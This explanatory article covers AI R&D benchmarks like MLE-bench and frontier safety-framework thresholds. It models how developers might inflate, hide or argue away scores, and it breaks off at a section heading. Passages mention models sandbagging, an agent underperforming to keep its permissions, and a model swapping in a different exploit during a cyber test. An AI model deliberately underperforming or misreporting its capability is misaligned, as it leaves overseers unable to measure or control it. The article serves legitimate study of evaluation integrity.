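# Conflicting developer incentives around AI research and development benchmark scores

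## Machine-learning benchmarks and capability thresholds

Companies that build large AI models test how well those models can do AI development tasks, such as training a model on a given dataset, speeding up a training run or finding the bug in a failed experiment. An ML engineering benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them.

A good score on an ML engineering benchmark helps sell a model. Customers who want an AI agent for software or data work can use it to compare products, as can investors and engineers choosing an employer. Developers also use the score, along with other tests, to judge how close a model is to needing extra safety precautions. In published policies known as safety frameworks, the largest developers name capabilities they consider dangerous and commit to extra precautions once a model has them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all list the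 ability to do or speed up AI research, because a model that improves AI could bring on other dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. A framework's AI R&D threshold is the level of this ability at which it requires further measures.

### How MLE-bench scores a model

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into an automated test. On Kaggle, people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset, and the best entrants win bronze, silver and gold medals. The team, all at OpenAI when they did the work, started from 5,673 finished competitions, dropped the less rigorously vetted "Community" ones, and screened the remaining 586 by hand for problems that resemble present-day ML engineering and grading that they could reproduce. The 75 tasks range from predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade to deciphering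 ancient scrolls. The team estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of them, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15, not counting the time that the models take to train.

Suppose a Kaggle competition that 2,000 human teams once entered asks for the probability that a medical scan shows a tumour. The AI agent gets the competition's description, a set of labelled scans to train on and a set of unlabelled ones to predict. Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth, and checked that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on both test sets. The agent then has 24 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A10 graphics processor to write code, train models, look at the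 errors and try again. It can use a validation server to check that its predictions file has the right format, but the server gives no score. Human entrants have an advantage here because many Kaggle competitions let them submit up to five times a day and see a public score each time.

When the agent submits its file, grading code computes the competition's original metric. For a yes-or-no question like this one, that might be the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen tumour scan a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. The score is then ranked against the human entries on the original leaderboard. In a competition with 2,000 teams, bronze goes to the top 10 per cent (rank 200 or better), silver to the top 5 per cent (rank 100) and gold to the top ten plus one more place for every 500 teams (rank 14). The benchmark's headline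 figure is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

The agent must use a separate model to produce predictions rather than write them from its own general knowledge, and it may not look up solutions online. Chan and colleagues use a language model to search the logs for violations, and a plagiarism detector to compare the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for each competition. A similarity above 60 per cent disqualifies the attempt.

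The best combination in the 2024 paper, OpenAI's o1-preview with software built for Kaggle, won a medal in 16.9 per cent of attempts, or about 13 competitions in 75. That result is now out of date, but the paper remains the fullest account of how the test behaves. It also shows that the medals make the comparison with people look more exact than it is. On average o1-preview won seven golds, while Kaggle requires five for the title of Grandmaster. Chan and colleagues caution that the agents had newer methods than many of the human entrants, that the datasets and grading differ slightly, and that some of the 75 competitions never awarded medals. In competitions with fewer than 250 teams, a bronze also requires only a top 40 per cent finish, which is much easier than reaching the top 10 per cent.

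Other tests more closely resemble research work. RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR published in November 2024, compares agents with human experts on seven open-ended research engineering problems. The experts worked on the problems for up to eight hours. PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, requires an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. It gives partial credit using grading lists that together contain more than 8,000 items.

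PostTrainBench tests post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. The agent gets a small raw model, one H100 processor and ten hours to raise the model's score on some target benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a system card being the document in which a developer reports a model's capability and safety tests at release, describes a "Lite" version with five hours and this reward:

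(agent's score − raw model's score) / (reference score − raw model's score)

The reference is an instruction-tuned version of the model, and the reward cannot go below 0 or above 1. If the raw model scores 20, the reference version 70 and the agent's version 45, the reward is 0.5. If the language model acting as judge detects that the agent trained on the test questions, the reward is 0.

### What can stand behind a high score

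A benchmark score depends on the model and everything around it, including its scaffold, the software that lets it run code, use tools and work in repeated steps. On MLE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o won medals in 0.8 per cent of attempts with one general-purpose scaffold, 4.4 per cent with another and 8.7 per cent with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle. The results differed partly because runs with the general-purpose scaffolds tended to end early, sometimes after a few minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution until the 24 hours ran out or it had produced 500 candidates.

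Elicitation is the wider effort spent on prompts, tools, computing time and tuning to bring out the best that a model can do. Repetition is the crudest kind. When Chan and colleagues gave o1-preview eight attempts at each competition and counted the competition as won if any attempt earned a medal, its score went from 16.9 to 34.1 per cent. They computed this from a larger pool of runs. If an agent has attempted a competition n times and c of those attempts earned a medal, the chance that k attempts drawn at random include at least one medal is

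1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. With 16 attempts, two of them successful, a single draw succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time and a draw of eight succeeds 77 per cent of the time. The average over all competitions is the published figure, which researchers call pass@k. It flatters the agent somewhat, since a real user has no answer key with which to pick out the winning attempt.

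Safety tests raise the opposite concern, because weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing with the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and to treating the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Developer sandbagging means deliberately doing less than this to keep the measured capability down. This differs from what OpenAI studies as "sandbagging", in which the model itself chooses to underperform.

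Targeted training means training on tasks chosen because they resemble a benchmark, whether or not they include the benchmark's own tasks. Chan and colleagues screened 586 competitions and left about 500 out of their benchmark. Some of these would be useless for training, for the same reasons the team rejected them. A developer could turn the rest into training exercises without using any test questions and still expect its model to win more medals, whether or not the model also got better at ordinary ML work.

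A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data. Winning Kaggle notebooks are on public websites, so models trained on web text have probably been trained on some of them. A plagiarism detector will catch copied code more easily than a memorised hint about which method works. Chan and colleagues also tried to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro but gave up because Google's interface kept blocking its output as recitation, which may indicate memorised solutions or just an oversensitive filter. A clearer case came from a 2026 cybersecurity test in which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a known flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine to exploit. The model failed, then recalled a different published flaw from the following year and successfully exploited that instead.

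Astra scored 100 per cent on the same cybersecurity test even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The test is saturated, meaning that scores are so high that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. MLE-bench has also become partly saturated, and OpenAI now uses a revised version that replaces the saturated competitions with newer ones.

### The AI R&D thresholds of three companies

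METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic released the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such a framework at some point between May 2025 and February 2026, when Anthropic's was at version 2.2. References to these frameworks need to state the version because companies revise them often and the wording matters.

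Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical, for each of the three kinds of capability it tracks, one of which is "AI Self-improvement". OpenAI was still applying these definitions to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although it had announced a month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework. Anthropic (2026) gives version 3.3, in effect since 26 May 2026, as its current Responsible Scaling Policy. The company rewrote the policy in February and clarified the AI R&D threshold in April. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, has two "critical capability levels" for machine-learning R&D.

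| Company and level | Definition | What crossing it obliges the company to do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | The model helps as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would if every OpenAI researcher had one as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Apply security controls of the "High" standard | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides, a board committee oversees |
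| OpenAI: Critical | Fully automated AI R&D, shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by a generational improvement (such as o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a "Critical" standard | As above |
| Anthropic: AI R&D threshold | AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace take one year | Account for the risk in public Risk Reports, which cover all deployed models | Anthropic; its Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review of a Risk Report and approves the choice of reviewers |
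| Google DeepMind: acceleration level 1 | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates | Security level 3, or another level that the company judges adequate; a safety case before external release and high-risk internal use | An internal "governance function" |
| Google DeepMind: automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | As above, but with security level 4, which the company recommends for the whole field | As above |

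Security here mostly means protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who steals them has the model. The security levels in Google DeepMind's framework follow a scale by the research institute RAND. At level 3, no employee should be able to access the weights alone, and at level 4 the company adds measures to isolate the weights. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

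The duties triggered by these thresholds differ. Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt to development. Google DeepMind's deployment conditions explicitly do not apply to further development, and the company can meet its security condition by judging its existing protection adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. At OpenAI's High level, the only duty specific to self-improvement is security, while for biology the company must also have safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI does list a report on safeguards against misaligned models as its response when a model reaches High in any category. Anthropic's old policy required the company, at its threshold, to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. The current policy relies on regular reports instead, and Anthropic has added a sentence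 clarifying that it may pause development even where the policy does not require a pause.

Each company judges its own model. The Substack analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* mostly approves of the April changes but calls the new section on governance thin, with little outside accountability. That criticism seems fair, since the section is one paragraph long and names no office or committee. OpenAI's account of who recommends and who decides is much more specific, though people outside the company take part only through the board.

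### From a score to a decision

In their introduction, Chan and colleagues themselves link MLE-bench to capability thresholds, proposing it as a measure of "model autonomy" in OpenAI's framework and of the corresponding capabilities in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. OpenAI has since split model autonomy into several parts, and only self-improvement has formal thresholds.

To help decide whether a model has reached a capability, a developer can set an indicative threshold, a test score that it treats as a sign, but not proof, of that capability. OpenAI sets these thresholds in advance for its automated tests. Before a release, staff run the tests and put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend nothing further. If a score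 exceeds its indicative threshold, the group weighs it alongside other evidence, including how sound the test is. The group can then find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" with outside experts or longer experiments.

One of OpenAI's self-improvement tests for GPT-6 Astra consists of 41 real bugs from the company's own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 32 of them (78.05 per cent), which OpenAI reported was below its indicative threshold for High. *GPT-6 Astra*, a long review of the system card on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for explaining poorly how to read the self-improvement results and at what point they would require a reaction. OpenAI is more open about how it set a threshold in biology. It says that setting one for a new test on how coronaviruses enter cells was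 difficult, and that it chose 0.75 on a composite scale through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.42. Such thresholds are reasonable guesses by informed people, and other informed people could have chosen 0.6.

Google DeepMind has similar "alert thresholds", which may combine test results with expert opinion and which a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the company finds the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold. That is sensible if the first threshold was too cautious, but it also means the company can move the threshold that triggers its own obligations.

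In a rule-out evaluation, the developer picks a test that any model above the capability threshold should pass, and infers that a model that fails is below it. This inference assumes that a dangerous model would pass and that the testers got the best out of this one. Poor elicitation makes the second assumption false, but this cannot be seen from the score. A pass removes the evidence of safety without showing that the model is dangerous, so a rule-out test becomes less useful as models saturate it. Anthropic encountered this problem in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D threshold then in force, but added that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

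Choosing a different test would not fully solve the problem, because the definitions in the table describe what happens to a research organisation rather than a test result. A Kaggle competition supplies a dataset, a metric and a deadline, so it leaves out much of a researcher's skill, which lies in deciding what to measure. Some tests are also much smaller in scale than frontier research. In one OpenAI test, the model must speed up the training of a small language model on a single processor, and OpenAI notes that success there does not demonstrate an ability to design and operate frontier training runs. Google DeepMind's acceleration level and the second half of OpenAI's Critical level also refer to progress that has already sped up, which no test before release can show.

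Faster engineering also does not translate directly into faster progress. When Anthropic clarified its threshold in April 2026, it said that the threshold means a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities advance, and that a doubling of researchers' productivity would not be enough. In a hypothetical research project, engineering takes 40 per cent of the calendar time and the rest goes on waiting for experiments, interpreting them and choosing the next one. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its former time, and research speeds up by a factor of about 1.6. Even if engineering became instant, the pace would double only if engineering had taken half the time, and would reach OpenAI's factor of five only if it had taken four fifths. The calculation ignores the possibility that a better engineer may also make the experiments themselves more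 efficient. A perfect score on MLE-bench would be compatible with almost any of these outcomes.

For this reason companies also look at their own research. Google DeepMind argues that it can do so for machine-learning R&D because it does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into using models for that purpose. This evidence is more closely related to the threshold definitions, but it still leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days after the Astra system card, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's High threshold is defined in terms of a mid-career research engineer for every researcher. How far an intern that can do several days of skilled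 work falls short of a mid-career engineer depends partly on how the job titles are interpreted.

### Objections to OpenAI's wording

Critics have examined OpenAI's definitions more closely than the others. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another LessWrong review, notes that the help described at the High level is cumulative. Because the baseline stays fixed at 2024, a series of modest improvements could push a model past the threshold even if no single release seemed like a large advance.

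The Critical level has drawn harsher criticism. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post, objects to both halves of the definition. The first half refers to a "superhuman research-scientist agent" but gives no criterion for one. Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and if OpenAI means something different in kind, it has not said what would count. The second half is measurable in principle but would be met late. At five times the 2024 pace, seven months bring almost three years' worth of progress (7 × 5 = 35 months), and the definition would apply only after "several months" at that pace. By then the company would have gone through much of the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. Measurement is also a problem, because someone has to decide which later improvement is equivalent to the step from o1 to o3, and how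 much of the speedup came from the model and how much from more computing power or staff.

OpenAI can partly answer these criticisms. The two halves of its definition of Critical are alternatives, so a sufficiently impressive agent could trigger that level without a wait of several months. OpenAI also describes High as the earlier milestone by which its investment in safety and security should be well advanced, and it promises extra safeguards for models that it only forecasts to reach Critical. These provisions address the criticism that the threshold comes too late better than the criticism that it is vague. The early trigger is only as reliable as the method for recognising a superhuman research scientist, and the post mainly calls for independent evaluators to make that judgement. It points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without independent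 evaluators.

Another objection is that the duty to halt after crossing the threshold lasts only until OpenAI specifies its response to Critical capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet done so. The framework has almost the same clause for cybersecurity, where a later case shows how it can work in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It kept many workloads paused until they met stricter security rules, extended its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the workloads being monitored, and released the model 27 days later, on 3 September. These precautions were substantial, but OpenAI itself set the conditions for resuming work.

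### The conflict

A developer whose model scores well on ML engineering tests has a better product to sell and a better chart for its launch material. Under the developer's safety framework, however, the same score brings the model nearer to an indicative threshold or means that the test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. Either result leads to security work, reports, possible delay and, in the extreme case, a halt. The developer therefore has a commercial incentive to use targeted training and generous elicitation, and an incentive under its safety framework to limit both. It chooses the training tasks, the scaffold and the number of attempts, and it also sets the indicative threshold and decides what a score on either side means.

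## A simple model of the two pressures

Simple algebra shows when a developer gains by raising its score, when it gains by holding the score down, and when its best option is to cross the threshold openly. The numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate how the two incentives interact.

A reported score R has three parts:

R = C + G − L

C is the AI model's true capability, meaning the score it would get if testers brought out its best and the developer had not trained it for this kind of test. G is the gain from targeted training, counting only the part that does not carry over to ordinary ML work. L is the loss from weak elicitation. In an honest report, G and L are both zero. The developer's payoff is

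payoff = b × R − K − penalty

where b is the commercial benefit of each reported point. K is the cost of crossing: security work, reports and delay. The developer pays it only if R reaches the indicative threshold T. The penalty is what the developer loses if someone discovers misreporting, multiplied by the chance of discovery. Suppose the test is out of 100, T is 60, b is 2 and K is 40. The units could be millions of dollars.

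### Inflating, hiding and crossing

If the true capability is 40, the score is far below the threshold and the developer earns 2 for each extra point, so it uses all the targeted training it can. If that training adds at most 5 points, the developer reports 45 and earns 90 rather than 80.

Ignoring targeted training, a developer whose model has a true capability of 70 earns 2 × 70 − 40 = 100 by reporting honestly. If it weakens its elicitation until the score falls just short of 60, it earns almost 120. Honest reporting also earns 120 at a true capability of 80, and above that it earns more than hiding. Before any penalty, hiding is therefore worthwhile up to K/b = 20 points above the threshold, because the lost sales over that range are smaller than the crossing cost.

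Targeted training lowers the true capability at which hiding stops being worthwhile from 80 to 75, because a developer that crosses the threshold can also add the 5 points from training. A developer just below the threshold has a reason to train less. With a true capability of 57, it could report 62, but it would then owe 40, so it stops training after gaining a little under 3 points. Reported scores therefore bunch just under 60, and similar bunching appears in some tests that banks and car makers run on themselves. Developers with a true capability between 55 and 60 hold back on training, and those between 60 and 75 run weak tests. Only the weak testing is developer sandbagging, but the published scores look the same.

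### What a penalty changes

Suppose the chance of discovery grows by 2 percentage points for each point of misreporting, in either direction, and discovery costs the developer 50. The expected penalty is 0.02 × 50 = 1 per point. With the 2 in lost sales, each hidden point now costs 3, so without targeted training the hiding range shrinks from 20 points to 40/3, or about 13. If discovery costs 150, the expected penalty is 3 per point and the range is 40/5 = 8 points. The table gives the most profitable report when targeted training can add up to 5 points.

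| True capability | No penalty | Penalty of 1 per point | Penalty of 3 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| 58 | just under 60 | just under 60 | 58 |
| 65 | just under 60 | just under 60 | just under 60 |
| 70 | just under 60 | just under 60 | 70 |
| 74 | just under 60 | 79 | 74 |
| 90 | 95 | 95 | 90 |

The larger penalty ends inflation, because each extra point loses the developer 3 and gains it 2, but it does not end hiding. A developer whose AI model is barely over the threshold can save 40 by lowering the score a fraction of a point, and a proportional penalty on so small a change will always be less than that. A flat penalty works better. If any misreporting, however slight, carries an expected penalty of P, the hiding range is (K − P)/b, which reaches zero when P equals the crossing cost K. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the fine would have to be 160.

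An auditor's choice of which reports to check also matters. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) proposes a scheme of random audits with a capped penalty, in which claiming more competence raises the chance of an audit. That suits commercial claims, where developers are tempted to exaggerate. For safety claims, the auditor should look most closely at scores just under the threshold.

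Penalties may be small in practice. Bova, Di Stefano and Han noted in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) that safety frameworks were voluntary commitments with no explicit consequences for companies that went back on them. A company that does so mainly risks its reputation.

### Competition between developers

So far each point has had a fixed value, but buyers compare products. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English language models, include a small game about contamination. Each developer chooses c, the degree to which it trains on benchmark data, from 0 to 1. Its payoff is

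m × (c − rivals' average c) − αc − βp(c) − γ

Here m is the value of being ahead, α is the direct cost of contamination, β is the penalty, p(c) is the chance of detection and γ is a fixed cost of contaminating at all. Suppose p(c) = c², m = 10, α = 2 and β = 20. The best choice is c = 0.2, which yields 8 × 0.2 − 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 before the fixed cost. If γ is below 0.8, every developer contaminates to the same degree, whatever the others do. No one ends up ahead, and each bears costs of 1.2 plus γ. If m is no larger than α, no one contaminates. The game covers only the upward pressure because it has no safety threshold, and it assumes that all developers face the same costs.

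Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model a game in which developers spread investment over several capabilities to maximise the share of comparisons they win. Developers with different strengths can keep distinct profiles. The chance of winning a comparison depends on the gap between two AI models. In the usual logistic form, a small improvement adds more than five times as much to that chance when the two are level as when one is already 3 units ahead. Raman and colleagues also found that the top of the field has become more crowded, using data from a site where users vote on competing answers and a service that gives access to many models.

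Crowding should therefore raise b. If b goes from 2 to 4, inflation becomes more tempting, but the hiding range halves from 20 points to 10 because a held-down score now loses more sales. However, close competition also increases the loss from a delay, which raises K, so it could increase or decrease hiding overall.

### How much depends on the score

A score above the indicative threshold does not always lead to the cost K. If the company's reviewers find a crossing with probability q, the expected crossing cost is qK and the hiding range is qK/b, which is 10 points at q = 0.5.

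K also depends on the framework. It may be small for Anthropic's reporting duties, which leaves little to gain from hiding. If K is 400 for the halt at OpenAI's Critical level, the hiding range is 200 points, twice the test's 100-point scale.

Stricter duties therefore make scores less trustworthy unless the penalty for misreporting rises too. Economists have studied the general problem. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) show that the more closely decisions follow data that other people can manipulate, the more people manipulate it and the less informative it becomes. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) reaches a similar result for an AI agent that can choose to perform below its ability. The agent does its best when the score does not affect its future permissions, and its incentive to underperform grows as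 the score counts for more. A developer with a private estimate of its model's capability faces much the same choice as the agent.

Splitting up the duties would help. If the developer owed 10 at each of 60, 70, 80 and 90, instead of 40 at 60, it would benefit from hiding only when the AI model was at most 5 points above a step. But a model at 62 would get only a quarter of the precautions.

### When the developer sets the rules

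With a true capability of 70 and a threshold of 60, the developer earns almost 120 by hiding it. If it instead raises the threshold to 75 before the result comes in, it can report 70 honestly and earn 140, with no penalty for misreporting. Google DeepMind has a similar option because it is free to move its alert thresholds.

The developer can also influence the outcome through its choice of tests. Suppose an AI model has a 70 per cent chance of exceeding the indicative threshold on each of three independent tests. If one high score is enough to trigger a review, the chance of a review is 97 per cent. If all three scores must be high, it is 34 per cent. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that firms gain by steering benchmark design towards their own strengths, and that they gain more when scores affect market access, regulation or reputation. By the same reasoning, a company would gain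 by steering safety tests towards tasks on which its AI models are weak.

Using many tests makes manipulation harder, though how much harder depends on the set of tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a collection of datasets as an election, with datasets as voters and AI models as candidates, and calculates how many datasets a developer must train on for its model to rank first.

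A developer can also choose among results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, had let a few companies test many variants in private and release only the best. If random noise in each variant's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants will on average score about 3 points too high.

The conflict largely disappears if customers and safety reviewers look at different tests. A developer with a true capability of 70 could then report 75 on the test in its launch material and just under 60 on the one in its system card, and earn 150, compared with at most 120 when both audiences see one score. The two pressures restrain each other only when both audiences see the same result from the same run.

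### When the developer wants the skill itself

A model that is good at AI research engineering is useful to its developer whether or not any customer sees its benchmark score. Suppose each point of true capability is worth 3 to the developer's own research. Raising C from 55 to 75 is then worth 60, more than the crossing cost of 40, even if the company sells nothing.

This changes what the developer trains for. A point of real skill is worth 5 (2 in sales and 3 in research), while a point of benchmark-specific gain is worth 2. The developer will prefer training for the skill unless benchmark-specific gain costs less than two fifths as much per point. The threshold also discourages training much less, since a developer can avoid K by reporting differently without giving up the capability.

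Weak testing is an awkward way to do this for a company that needs accurate measurements to direct its own research. It could run strong tests for itself and weak ones for its safety reviewers, but some staff would know about both. Arguing over what the score means is easier. With a true capability of 75, a developer earns 110 if it admits crossing the capability threshold and almost 120 if it hides its capability. These figures leave out the skill's internal value, which is 225 in every case. The developer could instead report the accurate score of 75, which loses it no sales, and argue that the result falls short of the threshold. If it has a three-in-four chance of persuading its reviewers, it earns 150 − 0.25 × 40 = 140 on average.

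Such arguments are often sound, but Bova and colleagues describe how they can go wrong. Even if no one intends to mislead, staff under a tight deadline may dismiss the first warning as a false positive and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, sometimes with new tests chosen for that purpose.

### Why silence may not count as bad news

A developer can also leave a result out. According to a classic argument in economics, this should not help. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may be vague or silent but cannot lie. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same logic, a buyer who hears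 "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six. A seller who foresees this discloses the full number.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and decides which to show. If the argument applied to AI, customers would assume a missing ML engineering score was terrible, and every developer with a better score would publish it.

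The argument only works if buyers can check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A medal rate on MLE-bench is fairly similar to the diamond's weight if outsiders can run the AI model under the same conditions. The claim that a model has not reached an AI R&D threshold is more like the doctor's claim, because it depends on how the company interprets its own definition of the threshold.

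Milgrom's buyer must also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Customers cannot see which tests a developer ran internally. If they do not know whether it ran a particular test, they cannot tell whether it is withholding a bad result or has no result to report. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. A launch chart with six results out of forty would not mislead such a buyer, but the buyer would know much less than someone who had seen all forty.

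Outsiders also disagree about which result is bad. A customer may suspect that a missing score is low, while a safety researcher may suspect that it is high. Philip Bond and Yao Zeng explain in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Silence is Safest* why a risk-averse firm may then keep quiet. Suppose a developer does not know whether its reader is an investor, who values it at its score, or a regulator, who values it at 100 minus its score. If it publishes a 95, it is valued at either 95 or 5. If it publishes nothing, and readers conclude that the score is equally likely to be 95 or 5, both value it at 50, which is the same average without the risk. A developer with a score of 50 takes no risk by publishing, because both readers value it at 50. In this account, firms with middling results therefore disclose and those with extreme results do not.

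The model fits AI imperfectly, because a developer knows that both customers and readers concerned about safety will see a public score, though it may be unsure whose reaction will matter more. According to the abstract of Bond and Zeng's paper, firms disclose less when rules require all disclosure to be public. Confidential reports to a regulator might therefore contain results that a system card would omit.

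Grossman offers a partial substitute for verification. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can guarantee it against breakdown. Similarly, a developer that reports that its AI model is below the threshold could agree in advance to a burdensome remedy if its research later speeds up by a stated amount. Someone would still have to measure the speed-up.

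### Models of capability testing under competition

In these examples, the developer knows the true capability and decides what to report. Bova and colleagues model a tester who is trying to find it out. They place dangers on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. Tests have a "sensitivity" at each level. If sensitivity is constant at k, the chance of failing to notice that an AI model is d units past a threshold is

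exp(−k × d)

With k = 0.5 and d = 5, the chance is about 8 per cent. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 beyond one unit past the threshold, perhaps because no one has paid for harder tests, the chance rises to exp(−0.5 − 0.4), or 41 per cent. In the paper's simulation, where the threshold itself is in the poorly tested range, the chance exceeds 80 per cent.

They then suppose that competition makes developers cut their investment in new tests. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, so the danger seems well understood. Then AI models outgrow the tests, and the estimate falls far below the actual danger. Bova and colleagues take the cut from earlier work on technology races rather than deriving it from developers' choices, so the simulation shows the consequences of neglect but not how likely it is. They also assume that no test ever overstates a danger, which excludes scores inflated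 by targeted training. They add to the simple model the possibility that L grows without anyone meaning to hide anything.

Other models tie safety to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises this literature, including a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Both firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, the leader pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome can persist.

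Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms' internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Holding down a benchmark score could have the same effect. Unlike K, the loss from going too far in their model comes from the danger itself, and both firms bear it. A developer that hides a crossing avoids K but leaves the danger in place for everyone.

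### Telling the cases apart

Each kind of behaviour should leave traces that outsiders could look for, although most have innocent explanations too.

| What the developer does | What outsiders would see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inflates the score | The score drops on new tasks of the same kind | The new tasks are harder |
| Runs weak tests to stay below the threshold | Scores bunch just under it; outside testers with better scaffolds or more computing time score much higher | The developer had little time or money for testing |
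| Holds back targeted training near the threshold | Scores bunch just under it; better elicitation adds little | Chance, or slower progress |
| Crosses openly | A score well above the threshold appears in both launch material and system card, and the extra precautions follow | None needed |
| Moves the threshold or replaces the test | The change comes soon after a high score, or shortly before an expected one | The test was saturated or faulty |
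| Reports different results to different audiences | The same test has a higher score in launch material than in the system card | Different versions or settings, openly stated |
| Argues the result away | Scores are high everywhere, and the reasons for discounting them change from release to release | The test is a poor measure of research ability |

Bunching is the hardest of these to establish. If scores were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, three or more of ten releases would fall in the 5 points below the threshold only about 1 per cent of the time. But scores tend to rise with each release, so an honest developer will probably pass through that range, and one that improves slowly may spend several releases there. A gap just above the threshold would be better evidence. Outsiders can look for either pattern only if the developer publishes the threshold along with the score.

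Retesting is more informative. Suppose a developer reports 59 against a threshold of 60. If outside testers get 72 with better elicitation, and about the same on new tasks, the developer's tests were too weak, whatever the reason. If they get 59 on the original tasks but 54 on equally difficult new ones, targeted training or contamination probably raised the score. Keeping test questions secret may make scores harder to inflate, but it doesn't guarantee a useful benchmark. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated developers, evaluators and users, and found that keeping questions private did not always narrow the gap between scores and user satisfaction.

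*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses only an AI system's sequence of results to distinguish deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability. The test would probably be less effective at detecting a developer who deliberately lowers a model's score, because a model that gets two hours instead of 24 will tend to fail the hardest tasks first, as a weaker model would.

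## What developers tell customers, recruits and safety readers

In the simple model, a developer earned most when customers and safety reviewers saw different scores for the same skill. Published documents allow a partial check, because a company often describes the same ability in both its launch material and its system card. For GPT-5.6 (July 2026) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the two documents use the same or similar tests and differ much more in emphasis than in the numbers.

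### The GPT-5.6 launch

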